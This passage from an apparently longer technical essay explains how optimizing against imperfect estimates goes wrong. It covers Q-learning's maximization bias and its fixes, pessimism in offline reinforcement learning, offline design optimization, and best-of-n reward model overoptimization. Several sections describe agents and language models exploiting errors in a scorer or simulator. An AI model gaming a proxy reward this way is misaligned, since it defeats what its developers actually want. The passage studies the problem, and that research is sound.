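The proxy gives the correct score to 999 of 1,000 policies and works well under moderate optimization, but a strict maximizer picks the one policy with an incorrect score.

Goldilocks' Law guarantees only that a suitable proxy and λ exist. It gives no method for finding them, and the improvement may be tiny. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating U as the agent acts, since their bound assumes the designer fixes it at the start. The designer could then give feedback on what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, which is close to the correction Grace had in mind.

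Theorem 1 requires an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Developers often stop reinforcement learning early and then deploy a system with fixed weights, which need not choose its actions this way. The paper does not establish when such systems are safe.

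## Maximization bias in Q-learning

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is a reinforcement-learning method in which an agent learns by trial and error how much reward each action leads to. Each learning step takes a maximum over the agent's own estimates. That maximum may cover only a few actions, such as four directions in a maze, so the agent can go wrong without a wide search. It can go wrong even if the reward matches the true objective V exactly, because the proxy here is the agent's estimate of the reward it will collect.

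### Where the maximum enters

An action value is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. Later rewards count for less, because the agent multiplies a reward that is t steps away by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's estimate for action a in state s. (This Q is unrelated to the base policy in the formula for KL divergence.) When the agent takes action a, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it updates the estimate:

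Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The step size α sets how far the estimate moves towards the learning target, r + γ · maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). Suppose the old estimate is 2, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9, α is 0.1, and the highest estimate in the new state is 5. The target is then 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, and the estimate rises to 2.35.

Learning one estimate from another in this way is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step without waiting for the attempt to end. The target should use the value of the best action in the new state, but the agent doesn't know that value, so it uses its highest estimate instead.

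### From noise to overestimation

Suppose a state has ten actions, all with a true value of 0, and the agent's estimates have independent normal errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, but the maximum is too low only if all ten are, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. The maximum estimate averages 1.54, although the true maximum is 0. This bias is the optimizer's curse occurring within a learning rule. The average is 0.56 for two actions and 2.51 for a hundred, so ten actions already produce more than half the bias of a hundred.

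Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the size of the bias for errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. If all m actions have the same true value, the learning target is too high by an average of

γ · ε · (m − 1) / (m + 1).

With ten actions, ε = 1 and γ = 0.95, the bias is 0.78. It is smaller if the actions differ in value, and it disappears if the best action is so much better than the rest that no error could make another score higher. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected more trouble in navigation, where many moves are about equally good, than in games with few good moves.

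Maximization bias doesn't require independent errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if all m actions in a state have the same true value, the errors sum to zero, and the average squared error is C, then the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C / (m − 1)). For ten actions with C = 1, this minimum is one third, reached when nine estimates are one third too high and one is 3 too low. The minimum falls as m grows, but the typical bias rises.

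The bias can also arise when the errors are not random. In a demonstration with ten actions, van Hasselt and colleagues fitted a polynomial for each action to exact true values at a few states. Between those states, each curve missed the true values in a different way, and the highest of the ten estimates was almost always too high. A more flexible polynomial matched the sampled states better but overestimated more elsewhere.

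### How the bias reaches earlier states

The inflated maximum becomes part of the target for the previous state, where the agent takes another maximum. Suppose a long chain of states has ten worthless actions in each state, and every estimate keeps a fresh error with a standard deviation of 1 on top of any bias it inherits. With γ = 0.95, the targets are too high by 1.46 one step back, 2.85 two steps back and 11.7 ten steps back, and the bias levels off at 29. With γ = 0.5, it would level off at 1.54.

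Overestimation can change which actions the agent chooses only if some estimates are inflated more than others. This is usually the case, because the bias depends on how many actions a state has, how close they are in value and how noisy the estimates are. In a task that gives a reward of 1 at a goal, with γ = 0.95, being ten steps away is worth only 0.03 more than being eleven steps away, so a small uneven bias can reverse their order. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that, in unfavourable conditions, an agent with five actions should fail to learn a 60-step path if ε exceeds 0.0094, which is less than 1% of the reward at the goal.

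They also tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision. With their most successful way of approximating the values, learning worked for a range of discount factors but failed completely at 0.98, the highest they tried. With a less successful approximation, the learned values were often at least 10 above their targets, although no true value could exceed 1.

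Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* has a two-state example in which the bias changes behaviour. The agent starts in state A. Going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, where the agent chooses among many actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. Going right is therefore better on average, but Q-learning can overestimate the value of going left because it uses the maximum of its noisy estimates for the actions in B, and this can make going left look better.

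In Sutton and Barto's simulation, Q-learning at first went left much more often than right. The agent chose at random a tenth of the time, so it would go left at least 5% of the time. Even after long training, Q-learning went left about five percentage points more often than it should have.

Suppose that B has ten actions and the agent tries each n times and averages the rewards. The highest average is then roughly −0.1 + 1.54/√n, which stays above zero, and so keeps attracting the agent to B, until each action has had about 237 tries. *ADDQ* (2025) proves that in a version of this problem with k actions, the bias after n episodes is at least of the order of σ√(k log k)/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The bias therefore also shrinks no faster than 1/√n there.

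The optimizer's curse does not change the ranking of options whose estimates are equally reliable. Bootstrapping can change the ranking of actions in A, even if the agent picks the best action in B, because one action's value includes B's inflated maximum and the other's includes no maximum.

### Selecting with one estimate and evaluating with another

Van Hasselt (2010), in *Double Q-learning*, proposed keeping two sets of estimates, Q₁ and Q₂, and learning them from separate experiences. After each step the agent picks one set at random to update. If it picks Q₁, the target is

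r + γ · Q₂(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the highest Q₁(s′, a).

Q₁ determines which action is selected, and Q₂ supplies its value. If Q₁ overrates an action by chance, Q₂ is no more likely than usual to overrate it too. In the ten-action state, the selected action's score averages 1.54 under Q₁ but 0, the correct value, under Q₂.

When the actions differ in value, this method tends to underestimate the maximum value. Q₂ gives an unbiased estimate of the value of the action that Q₁ selects, but Q₁ sometimes selects the wrong one. Suppose that two actions are worth 1 and 0, with unit normal errors as before. Q₁ selects the worse action 24% of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.76, which is 0.24 too low. The ordinary maximum averages 1.20, which is 0.20 too high.

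Van Hasselt tested Q-learning and Double Q-learning on roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of 5.3 cents, or walk away. After 100,000 trials of every action, Q-learning with a step size of 1/n valued each bet between $22.63 and $22.67. The bets were almost equally overrated, but walking away was worth exactly 0, so an agent that followed these values would never walk away. Double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster.

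The error persisted despite so much data because every bet led back to the same table, so the agent valued each bet mostly by its own inflated estimate of future winnings. With γ = 0.95, an overestimate shared by all the bets shrinks by only a fraction 0.05/n on the nth update. At that rate, less than half of an early error disappears over 100,000 updates. Another step-size rule, with larger later updates, brought the estimates down to about $9.60.

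In a second test, on a small grid, Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting state's value was not much more accurate. An agent can choose well with inaccurate values if it ranks the actions correctly.

### Neural networks and Atari games

The Deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table of estimates with a neural network. To keep the learning targets stable, DQN computes them with a target network, an older copy of the main network that is refreshed at intervals. In Double DQN, van Hasselt and colleagues used this copy as the second set of estimates, so the current network chooses the action and the older copy evaluates it.

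"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" compared DQN with Double DQN on 49 Atari games. The games were deterministic, so random rewards could not have caused any overestimation, but DQN still overestimated action values in all 49. On Asterix and Wizard of Wor, its scores fell as its estimates rose sharply during training.

Double DQN raised the median score from DQN's 93.5% to 114.7% and the mean from 241.1% to 330.3%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. The two methods differed only in their learning target, so the gain is good evidence that overestimation hurt performance. But the effect varied between games. On Pong, DQN played almost perfectly even though it overestimated slightly. On Centipede, Double DQN did worse, scoring 21% against DQN's 63%.

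The older copy shares most of the current network's errors, so its estimates are not independent. If the two networks' errors have a correlation of 0.9 in the ten-action state, the bias falls only from 1.54 to 0.9 × 1.54, or 1.38. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated action values in 56 of 57 Atari games.

The researchers trained two sets of estimates that supplied each other's targets, as in the original method, but shared most of one network. This reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and raised the average of the middle half of scores by 31% over Double DQN. Two fully separate networks lowered the estimates further, often making them too low, and improved on Double DQN by only 23%. When the researchers also gave each network its own store of experience, overestimation fell again, but performance became much worse.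 Removing bias can therefore do more harm than good, for instance because each network has less data to learn from.

### Overestimation without an explicit maximum

A robot arm can apply any amount of force within a range, so an agent controlling it can't list every action and take the highest-scoring one. Actor-critic methods handle this with two networks, a critic that estimates the value of actions and an actor that chooses them. Training adjusts the actor in small steps towards actions that the critic scores more highly.

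Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* that training an actor on a critic's value estimates also leads to overestimation under fairly mild assumptions. They compared two small updates to the actor. One follows the critic's estimates, including their errors, and gives the actor that training yields. The other follows the true values and gives an ideal actor. The critic scores the trained actor at least as highly as the ideal one, although the ideal actor's true value is at least as high. So if the critic does not underestimate the ideal actor on average, its estimate for the trained actor must be either correct or too high. The bias from one step may be tiny, but a critic that overrates a poor action makes the actor choose it more often, and the critic's next training targets then include the inflated value.

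Occasional random choices don't reduce the bias much either. If the target is the average value under a policy that takes the highest-scoring action 90% of the time and a random action otherwise, the bias in the ten-action state falls only from 1.54 to 1.38. Any process that reliably favours high estimates will also favour some overestimates.

Fujimoto and colleagues found that Double DQN's remedy did little in this setting, because the actor changes slowly, so the current and older networks are too similar. Their method, TD3, trains two critics and uses the lower of their two values for the chosen action. They prefer underestimates because the actor avoids actions with low scores, so those scores rarely enter later targets. But an agent that avoids a good action may never learn that it was good.

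In tests on simulated walking and running, they removed the two-critic minimum from TD3 and kept everything else:

| Task | Score with the minimum | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |

Taking the minimum made a very large difference for the four-legged Ant and almost none for HalfCheetah, so the harm from overestimation depends heavily on the task.

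### Larger ensembles

Other methods use more than two sets of estimates. Averaged-DQN averages the estimates from several past copies of the network before it takes the maximum, which reduces the noise. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) takes the lowest of several estimates for each action, then the highest of these values across actions. The designer can adjust the bias by changing the number of estimates.

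The ten-action state allows a direct comparison, if all the errors are independent unless stated otherwise:

| How the agent computes the value of the state | Average error |
|---|---|
| Highest of ten single estimates, as in Q-learning | +1.54 |
| Second estimate of the winner, with errors correlated at 0.9 | +1.38 |
| Highest after averaging five estimates per action | +0.69 |
| Highest after taking the lowest of two estimates per action | +0.67 |
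| Highest after taking the lowest of four estimates per action | About 0 |
| Independent second estimate of the winner, as in Double Q-learning | 0 |
| Lower of two estimates of the winner, as in TD3 | −0.05 |

The bias is zero with four estimates only because there happen to be ten equal actions. The same rule would underestimate with two actions and overestimate with a hundred. No fixed ensemble size suits every state. The errors of real networks are also never fully independent, and adding more networks doesn't help if they all make the same mistake.

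Every method in the table still involves choosing the highest-scoring action. The remedies make it less likely that the errors that led to an action being chosen also inflate its estimated value. Averaging the estimates or taking the lowest one can also change which action is chosen.

### Large action sets and language models

Newer methods have not eliminated the problem. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reports that existing corrections still leave biased estimates when there are many actions, as in recommender systems, and that the bias grows with the number of actions. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still builds on TD3 and its two critics.

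A language model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary that may contain 100,000 entries. If all 100,000 had a true value of zero and their estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate would average about 4.4. This suggests that token-level Q-learning risks large overestimates, although a network's errors on similar tokens are far from independent, and most tokens are so clearly wrong in context that they would rarely have the highest estimate.

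The most common reinforcement-learning methods for language models do not train toward the highest of many estimates, as Q-learning does. They sample whole responses, score them, and make those that score above a baseline more likely. The baseline is an average score, or a prediction of it, rather than a maximum. The model can still learn to exploit errors in the scorer, but that is a different problem from an agent overestimating its own future rewards.

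### What new experience can correct

An agent that keeps acting in its environment tends to try the actions it overrates, and the rewards it receives lower its estimates. Van Hasselt notes that this helps Q-learning, because an agent that mostly takes its highest-rated action gathers the most data on the actions it has most likely overrated. In the two-state example, each unnecessary trip to B gives the agent another sample of B's poor rewards.

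This works faster when more of the target is real reward. In state B, each action ends the episode, so the target is the reward itself. At the roulette table, most of the target was the agent's own estimate. Thrun and Schwartz therefore suggested targets that include the actual rewards from several steps before using an estimate.

The correction also requires the agent to visit the states where its estimates are wrong, which an agent learning from a fixed set of recorded data can't do. It fixes only errors in predicting reward, so if the reward itself counts Liemonds as diamonds, neither more experience nor Double Q-learning will stop the agent from making them.

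## Pessimism when learning from fixed data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on data already collected, such as records of past medical treatments or car journeys. Developers use it where letting an untrained agent experiment would be dangerous or expensive. Q-learning's maximization bias does more harm here because the agent can't try the actions it overrates.

Suppose a state has ten actions and the records contain only one of them, which is worth 1. The other nine are worth 0, but the agent has to extrapolate their values from other data, with independent normal errors that have a standard deviation of 1. There is a 79% chance that at least one of the nine looks better than the recorded action. If one does, the agent keeps the overestimate and uses it in the learning targets for earlier states. A million more records of the recorded action would not help, because they contain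 nothing about the other nine.

### Extrapolation error

In *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this problem extrapolation error, which arises when a value estimate depends on actions that are rare or absent in the data. They give three causes. If there are no records near an action, its estimate can be arbitrarily wrong. If there are only a few records and the outcome is partly random, the agent learns the wrong probabilities. And a network fits best where the records are dense, but the new policy may choose actions elsewhere.

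They tested this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with an actor-critic method called DDPG. In each experiment, one agent collected data and a second agent learned from the same data without ever acting. The data came from three sources:

- **Final buffer.** Everything the first agent did over a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions for variety.
- **Concurrent.** The first agent's experience as it trained, with both agents learning from it at the same time.
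- **Imitation.** A million steps from an agent that was already an expert.

The second agent did much worse than the first in all three experiments. The concurrent result is the most striking, because the second agent fell far behind in every trial even though both agents used the same algorithm and identical data. The main difference was that the data recorded the consequences of the first agent's choices, not the second's. With expert data, the second agent soon moved to actions the expert never took, its value estimates diverged, and it failed to learn. High-quality data therefore don't protect against extrapolation error, since an expert's records contain few examples of bad actions and their results.

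The problem also appeared in Atari games, which have only a few possible actions. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing algorithms trained on fixed data from a single policy did worse than that policy.

### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

A pessimistic agent lowers each estimate by an amount that reflects how uncertain it is, then takes the highest result. For an option a, the score is

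μ̂(a) − Γ(a),

where μ̂(a) is the estimated reward and Γ(a) is the penalty. Statisticians call this score a lower confidence bound if the true value is unlikely to be below it.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the penalty is 1/√n for an option with n trials. An option that averages 0.60 over 1,000 trials scores 0.60 − 0.03 = 0.57. An option that averages 0.95 over two trials scores 0.95 − 0.71 = 0.24. An agent that maximized the raw average would take the second option, but a pessimistic agent takes the first. A third option that averaged 0.80 over 25 trials would score 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60 and beat both, so the pessimistic agent doesn't always take the option with the most trials.

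Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, proved how well this rule works. The one-step case takes a single line. Let μ(a) be the true average reward of option a, and suppose that no estimate is wrong by more than its penalty. If â is the option with the highest penalized score and b is any other option, then

μ(â) ≥ μ̂(â) − Γ(â) ≥ μ̂(b) − Γ(b) ≥ μ(b) − 2Γ(b).

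The first and last steps hold because each penalty is at least as large as the error in its estimate, and the middle step holds because â has the highest score. The chosen option is therefore at most 2Γ(b) worse than b. If the option with 1,000 trials is the best one, the agent loses at most 0.06, however many poorly tested options are available. Without the penalty, the bound on the loss would be Γ(b) + Γ(â), and argmax tends to choose an â with a large error.

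The pessimistic rule is still an argmax, so the agent can search without limit, provided that the penalties cover the errors. Covering them gets harder as the number of options grows. Suppose there are 10,000 worthless options, each tried twice, and the rewards have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best average among them will be about 2.7. After a penalty of 0.71, it is still 2.0, which beats the 0.57 scored by the option with 1,000 trials. If every penalty is multiplied by √(2 ln 10,000), or about 4.3, the best of the worthless options scores about −0.3 and the option with 1,000 trials scores 0.46.

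### Which actions the data must cover

Jin and colleagues prove that, in a task with several steps, the agent's total reward falls short of the best policy's by at most twice the sum of the penalties along the path that the best policy would take. If that path has 20 steps, each with a penalty of 0.05, the shortfall is at most 2 × 20 × 0.05 = 2 points. The sum excludes penalties for actions that the best policy never takes.

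Coverage is how well the data represent the behaviour of a good policy. Most earlier guarantees required the data to cover every action in every state, which real data rarely do. With pessimism, covering one good policy is enough. For example, the records of careful drivers contain few crashes, but a pessimistic agent doesn't need to see crashes because it gives low scores to manoeuvres missing from the data. The records of reckless drivers would contain many crashes but might still be useless, because they would not show how to drive well.

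For environments where rewards and transitions are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues show that if K recorded episodes cover the best policy well, the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so four times as much data halves it. They also prove that no other method can do substantially better in the worst case. If a good policy needs an action that the data never contain, the penalty for that action may be as large as all the reward still available, and the bound then puts no useful limit on the loss.

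### Choosing among recorded actions

Applying the rule directly requires a penalty for every action, which is hard to calculate for a neural network. An alternative is to keep the agent close to the actions in the data. Fujimoto and colleagues responded to their experiments by proposing Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), in which a generative model learns to suggest actions like the recorded ones. The agent draws several suggestions, adjusts each slightly and takes the one with the highest estimated value. The method is imitation if the agent draws one suggestion and makes no adjustment, and ordinary Q-learning if suggestions and adjustments are unlimited.

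BCQ was the only method tested that matched or beat the policy that had collected the data in every task. In one task, it did much better than a demonstrator that acted at random 30% of the time and added heavy noise to its other actions. Starting from any recorded state, a simple version of BCQ without neural networks provably does at least as well as the policy that collected the data, if the environment has finitely many states and no randomness.

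Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never asks for the value of an unrecorded action during training. For each state s it learns a number m(s) by minimizing

|τ − 1(Q(s, a) < m(s))| · (Q(s, a) − m(s))²

over the recorded actions, where the indicator 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The setting τ, between 0 and 1, determines how much more it matters to be too low than too high. Suppose a state has four equally common recorded actions, worth 0, 0, 0 and 1. With τ = 0.5, m is their average, 0.25. With τ = 0.9 it is 0.75, and with τ = 0.99 it is 0.97. As τ approaches 1, m approaches the highest value among the recorded actions.

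The agent uses m(s′) in its learning targets where Q-learning would use a maximum over all actions. It then learns a policy by imitating the recorded actions, giving more weight to those whose value exceeds m. The weight is e raised to β times the excess, so with β = 3 the action worth 1 gets about 20 times the weight of an action worth 0.

Getting closer to the maximum isn't always better, even among recorded actions. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ reduced IQL's total return by 16.2%. But leaving out reward normalization, a routine implementation detail, reduced it by 17.2%, so the drop from a high τ is only weak evidence specifically against strong maximization.

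### Lowering the value of unrecorded actions

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) leaves every action available but trains the agent to give low values to those missing from the data. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add this term to the usual loss, averaged over the recorded states and actions:

α · [log Σₐ′ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)].

The sum runs over all actions a′ in state s, and a is the recorded one. The logarithm of the sum is close to the highest estimate, so the term is large when an unrecorded action has a higher estimate than the recorded one. If the recorded action has an estimate of 1 and the only alternative has 3, the bracket equals 2.13. Lowering the alternative's estimate to 0 reduces the bracket to 0.31.

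Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the agent doesn't overestimate the average value of its own policy. It can still overestimate the value of an individual action. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on the field, notes that the method needs no explicit measure of uncertainty. However, someone has to choose α.

Model-based methods first learn a simulator from the data and then train the agent inside it. The agent may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes. To prevent this, MOPO and MOReL, both from 2020, train several simulators and treat disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. MOPO replaces the predicted reward r with r − λu, where u measures the disagreement and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is 2, an action with a predicted reward of 1.0 and a disagreement of 0.3 scores 0.4, and one with a predicted reward of 0.7 and a disagreement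 of 0.05 scores 0.6.

MOReL penalizes the agent only when the simulators disagree by more than a threshold. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* describes how the agent then enters a state called HALT, which it can't leave, and receives a large negative reward. *MOPO* (2020) gives a guarantee, much like that of Jin and colleagues, that the agent will do nearly as well as the best policy that stays where the simulator is reliable. *MOReL* (2020) stresses that the simulator also lets the agent improve in situations that aren't in the data but can be predicted from it.

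### Which methods have held up

Each of these methods looked very strong when it was new, but later comparisons are less favourable. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues reported that CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods, and *MOReL* claimed the best results on standard control tasks. In 2021, Kostrikov and colleagues claimed the best results for IQL on D4RL, the most widely used set of offline benchmarks.

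*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on nine datasets, and none did well on all of them. The most reliable were IQL and ReBRAC, a variant of TD3 that penalizes departures from the recorded actions. On every dataset that didn't involve simulated walking or running, MOPO, MOReL and a related method ranked sixth or lower and failed to beat behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions. The researchers left CQL out of their combined algorithm because they thought its performance didn't justify its complexity.

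The disagreement penalty may not be the main reason the model-based methods did poorly. When Jackson and colleagues kept MOPO's simulators but trained the agent with ReBRAC, the combination beat the other model-based methods on six of the nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) also reports success with a MOPO-style penalty on real robots.

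Jackson and colleagues also found that many earlier results weren't fully offline, because researchers had chosen their settings by running the trained agents in the real environment. Choosing this way is also subject to the optimizer's curse. Some ReBRAC policies for Hopper had lower average returns than others but higher returns in their best episodes. When Jackson and colleagues tested each policy for a single episode and kept the one with the highest return, testing more policies made them more likely to pick one with a lower average.

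*JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering ten methods and 114 datasets. The best method overall on robotics and other continuous tasks was ACT, which imitates short sequences of recorded actions. On Atari games, the best was behaviour cloning restricted to the best recorded episodes. Neither method chooses actions by comparing estimated values, so neither is exposed to overestimation as Q-learning is. The Atari method does select for high scores, but only among episodes that actually happened.

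The value-based methods did well in some settings and badly in others. IQL had the highest average score on simulated walking and running after the researchers discarded the top and bottom quarters of the scores. BCQ was best at steering a point through mazes but did poorly on Atari. CQL came last on the continuous tasks and third on Atari. Omi and colleagues reran the original CQL code and got similar results, so an error in their own version is unlikely to explain CQL's poor results.

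They also found that rankings depend heavily on how the comparison is done. Careful tuning moved IQL ahead of BCQ. On random subsets of 10 to 15 continuous-control datasets, a typical size for a published evaluation, the winner differed from the winner on the full set 20% to 25% of the time. The early claims may therefore have been accurate for the datasets used to support them. The evidence supports staying close to the data more clearly than it supports any particular penalty.

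### Designing proteins and robots from old data

The same problem arises without any series of actions. A laboratory might have thousands of measured protein sequences and want a better one without making more measurements. It can train a network to predict the measured property, then change a sequence step by step to raise the prediction. Most possible inputs are not working designs, so the search can easily leave the small region of valid designs and end at something that "fools" the network (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021, *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*).

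Their remedy adapts CQL. During training, they modify known designs for 50 steps to raise the current network's predictions, and add a loss that lowers the predictions for the modified designs and raises them for the originals. They then search for new designs using the same number of steps. They prove a lower bound that holds on average, under several assumptions, and only for designs this search can reach. A stronger optimizer could find designs that the bound doesn't cover.

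They compared this method with others on seven tasks. Each method proposed 128 designs, and its score is the true value of the best one. The table shows five of the tasks and includes plain gradient ascent, run either on one network's prediction or on the lowest prediction of several networks. Scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Best design in the data | One network | Lowest of several |
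|---|---|---|---|
| Body of a four-legged "Ant" robot | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.479 |
| Body of the "D'Kitty" robot | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.889 |
| Superconducting material | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.506 |
| Fluorescent protein | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.864 |
| DNA sequence that binds a protein | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.984 |

For the Ant robot, optimizing the learned score gave a worse design than taking the best one in the data. Using the lowest of several predictions helped, but the result was still worse than the best design in the data. In the last three rows, plain ascent found much better designs than any in the data, so optimizing a learned score doesn't always fail. The DNA sequences are only eight letters long, which leaves far less room for strange designs than the Ant's 60 continuous dimensions.

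Trabucco and colleagues report that their conservative model was the only method to beat the best recorded design on every task. Its average score, scaled to make the tasks comparable, was 0.985, against 0.750 for plain ascent. It also stayed more stable as the search took more steps. But on the DNA-binding task it scored 0.945, slightly below plain ascent. In three of the seven tasks, including the superconductors and the fluorescent proteins, the "true" value was another trained model's prediction, so these results don't establish that the designs would work in a laboratory.

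### What pessimism costs

A pessimistic agent passes over good options that have little data behind them. If a new treatment is worth 0.90 and averages 0.90 over four trials, it scores 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 and loses to the option that scores 0.57. An agent that can gather data often adds the uncertainty to the estimate instead, so that it tries unfamiliar options and learns about them. The treatment would then score 1.40 and its rival 0.63. Pessimism makes sense when mistakes do serious harm or when nobody can collect more data, but it rules out good options unnecessarily when trying them is easy and safe.

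If the penalty is too weak, the agent still exploits errors, and if it is too strong, the agent stays close to the data even when much of that data is poor. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that CQL's performance fell in two simulated running tasks as the share of random behaviour mixed with expert data grew.

### When the uncertainty estimate is wrong

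The guarantees assume that the penalty is at least as large as the error. *False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) identifies the remaining problem as finding such a penalty that is still small enough to be useful. Nobody has a general solution for neural networks, and *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) notes that MOPO relies on rules of thumb about how much its simulators disagree. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to match expert behaviour even when the data contain it, although in theory well-calibrated penalties should give only safe improvements.

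Disagreement is an unreliable measure of error because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. Suppose five simulators all predict a reward of about 5 for an action that is really worth 0, and they disagree by only 0.01. Even with λ = 10, the action scores 4.9. As in Yudkowsky's objection to Bayesian corrections, a wide search will favour cases like this, where the estimate is too high and the penalty too low. Restricting the agent to recorded actions reduces the risk by giving it fewer actions to search.

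Pessimism also does not help if the reward itself counts Liemonds as diamonds, because the penalty on Liemonds would be small if the data contained many records of making them.

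## Best-of-n sampling and the size of the search

BCQ draws several actions from a model of past behaviour and takes the one with the highest estimated value. Best-of-n sampling does much the same with a language model. For each prompt, it draws n responses from the base policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. It needs no further training, and developers can change n at any time.

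### How n sets the optimization pressure

When n is 1, best-of-n sampling is an ordinary draw from the base policy. As n grows, it approaches an argmax over everything the base policy can produce. Developers can therefore adjust the level of optimization between these two extremes by changing n.

We can calculate the pressure exactly if no two responses have the same score. Let u be the share of the base policy's output that scores below a given response. For a random draw, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The winner of n draws falls below u only if all n do, which has a probability of uⁿ, so the winner's density at u is n · uⁿ⁻¹. Since log u averages −1/n for the winner, the KL divergence from the base policy is

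KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| n | KL divergence in nats | Winner's average percentile on the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998 |

Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 takes 60 times as much computation and adds only 4.1 nats. If responses repeat or tie, the formula gives an upper bound. When the base policy chooses between two responses with equal probability, best-of-n sampling can't move further from it than log 2, or 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn.

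Best-of-n can't make any response more than n times as likely as it was under the base policy, because a response has to be among the n draws to be chosen.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic measurement of how V changes as n grows, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge enough responses would have been very expensive, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as V. They trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's comparisons of pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model's responses against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

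The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and V measured from its level under the base policy, these curves fitted well:

- **Best-of-n:** V = d · (α − β · d)
- **Reinforcement learning:** V = d · (α − β · log d)

The coefficient α determines the early rise and β the later decline, and both depend on the proxy. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, before they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The curve still predicted the results well in this larger range.

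The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the other curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). If α is four times β, best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 draws. At 60,000 draws the gain in V is still two-thirds of its peak, and V doesn't drop back to the base policy's level until about 24 million draws. If α is six times β, the peak moves to about 22,000 draws. A modest improvement in the proxy can therefore make a much larger search worthwhile. The formula also implies that V eventually falls without limit, which can't be true for texts of bounded length.

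Larger proxies led to higher gold scores and a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times made no difference, whereas training it on four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. The size of the model that wrote the responses mattered surprisingly little. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

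Reinforcement learning required far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to raise V and to lower it again. KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods because training can change a model's responses in ways that affect neither score, increasing the divergence without adding to the optimization. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the results looked more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. An explicit KL penalty worked no better than stopping early.

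*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the reinforcement-learning curve to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score. The curve fitted well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n curve. The data therefore don't show which form is right.

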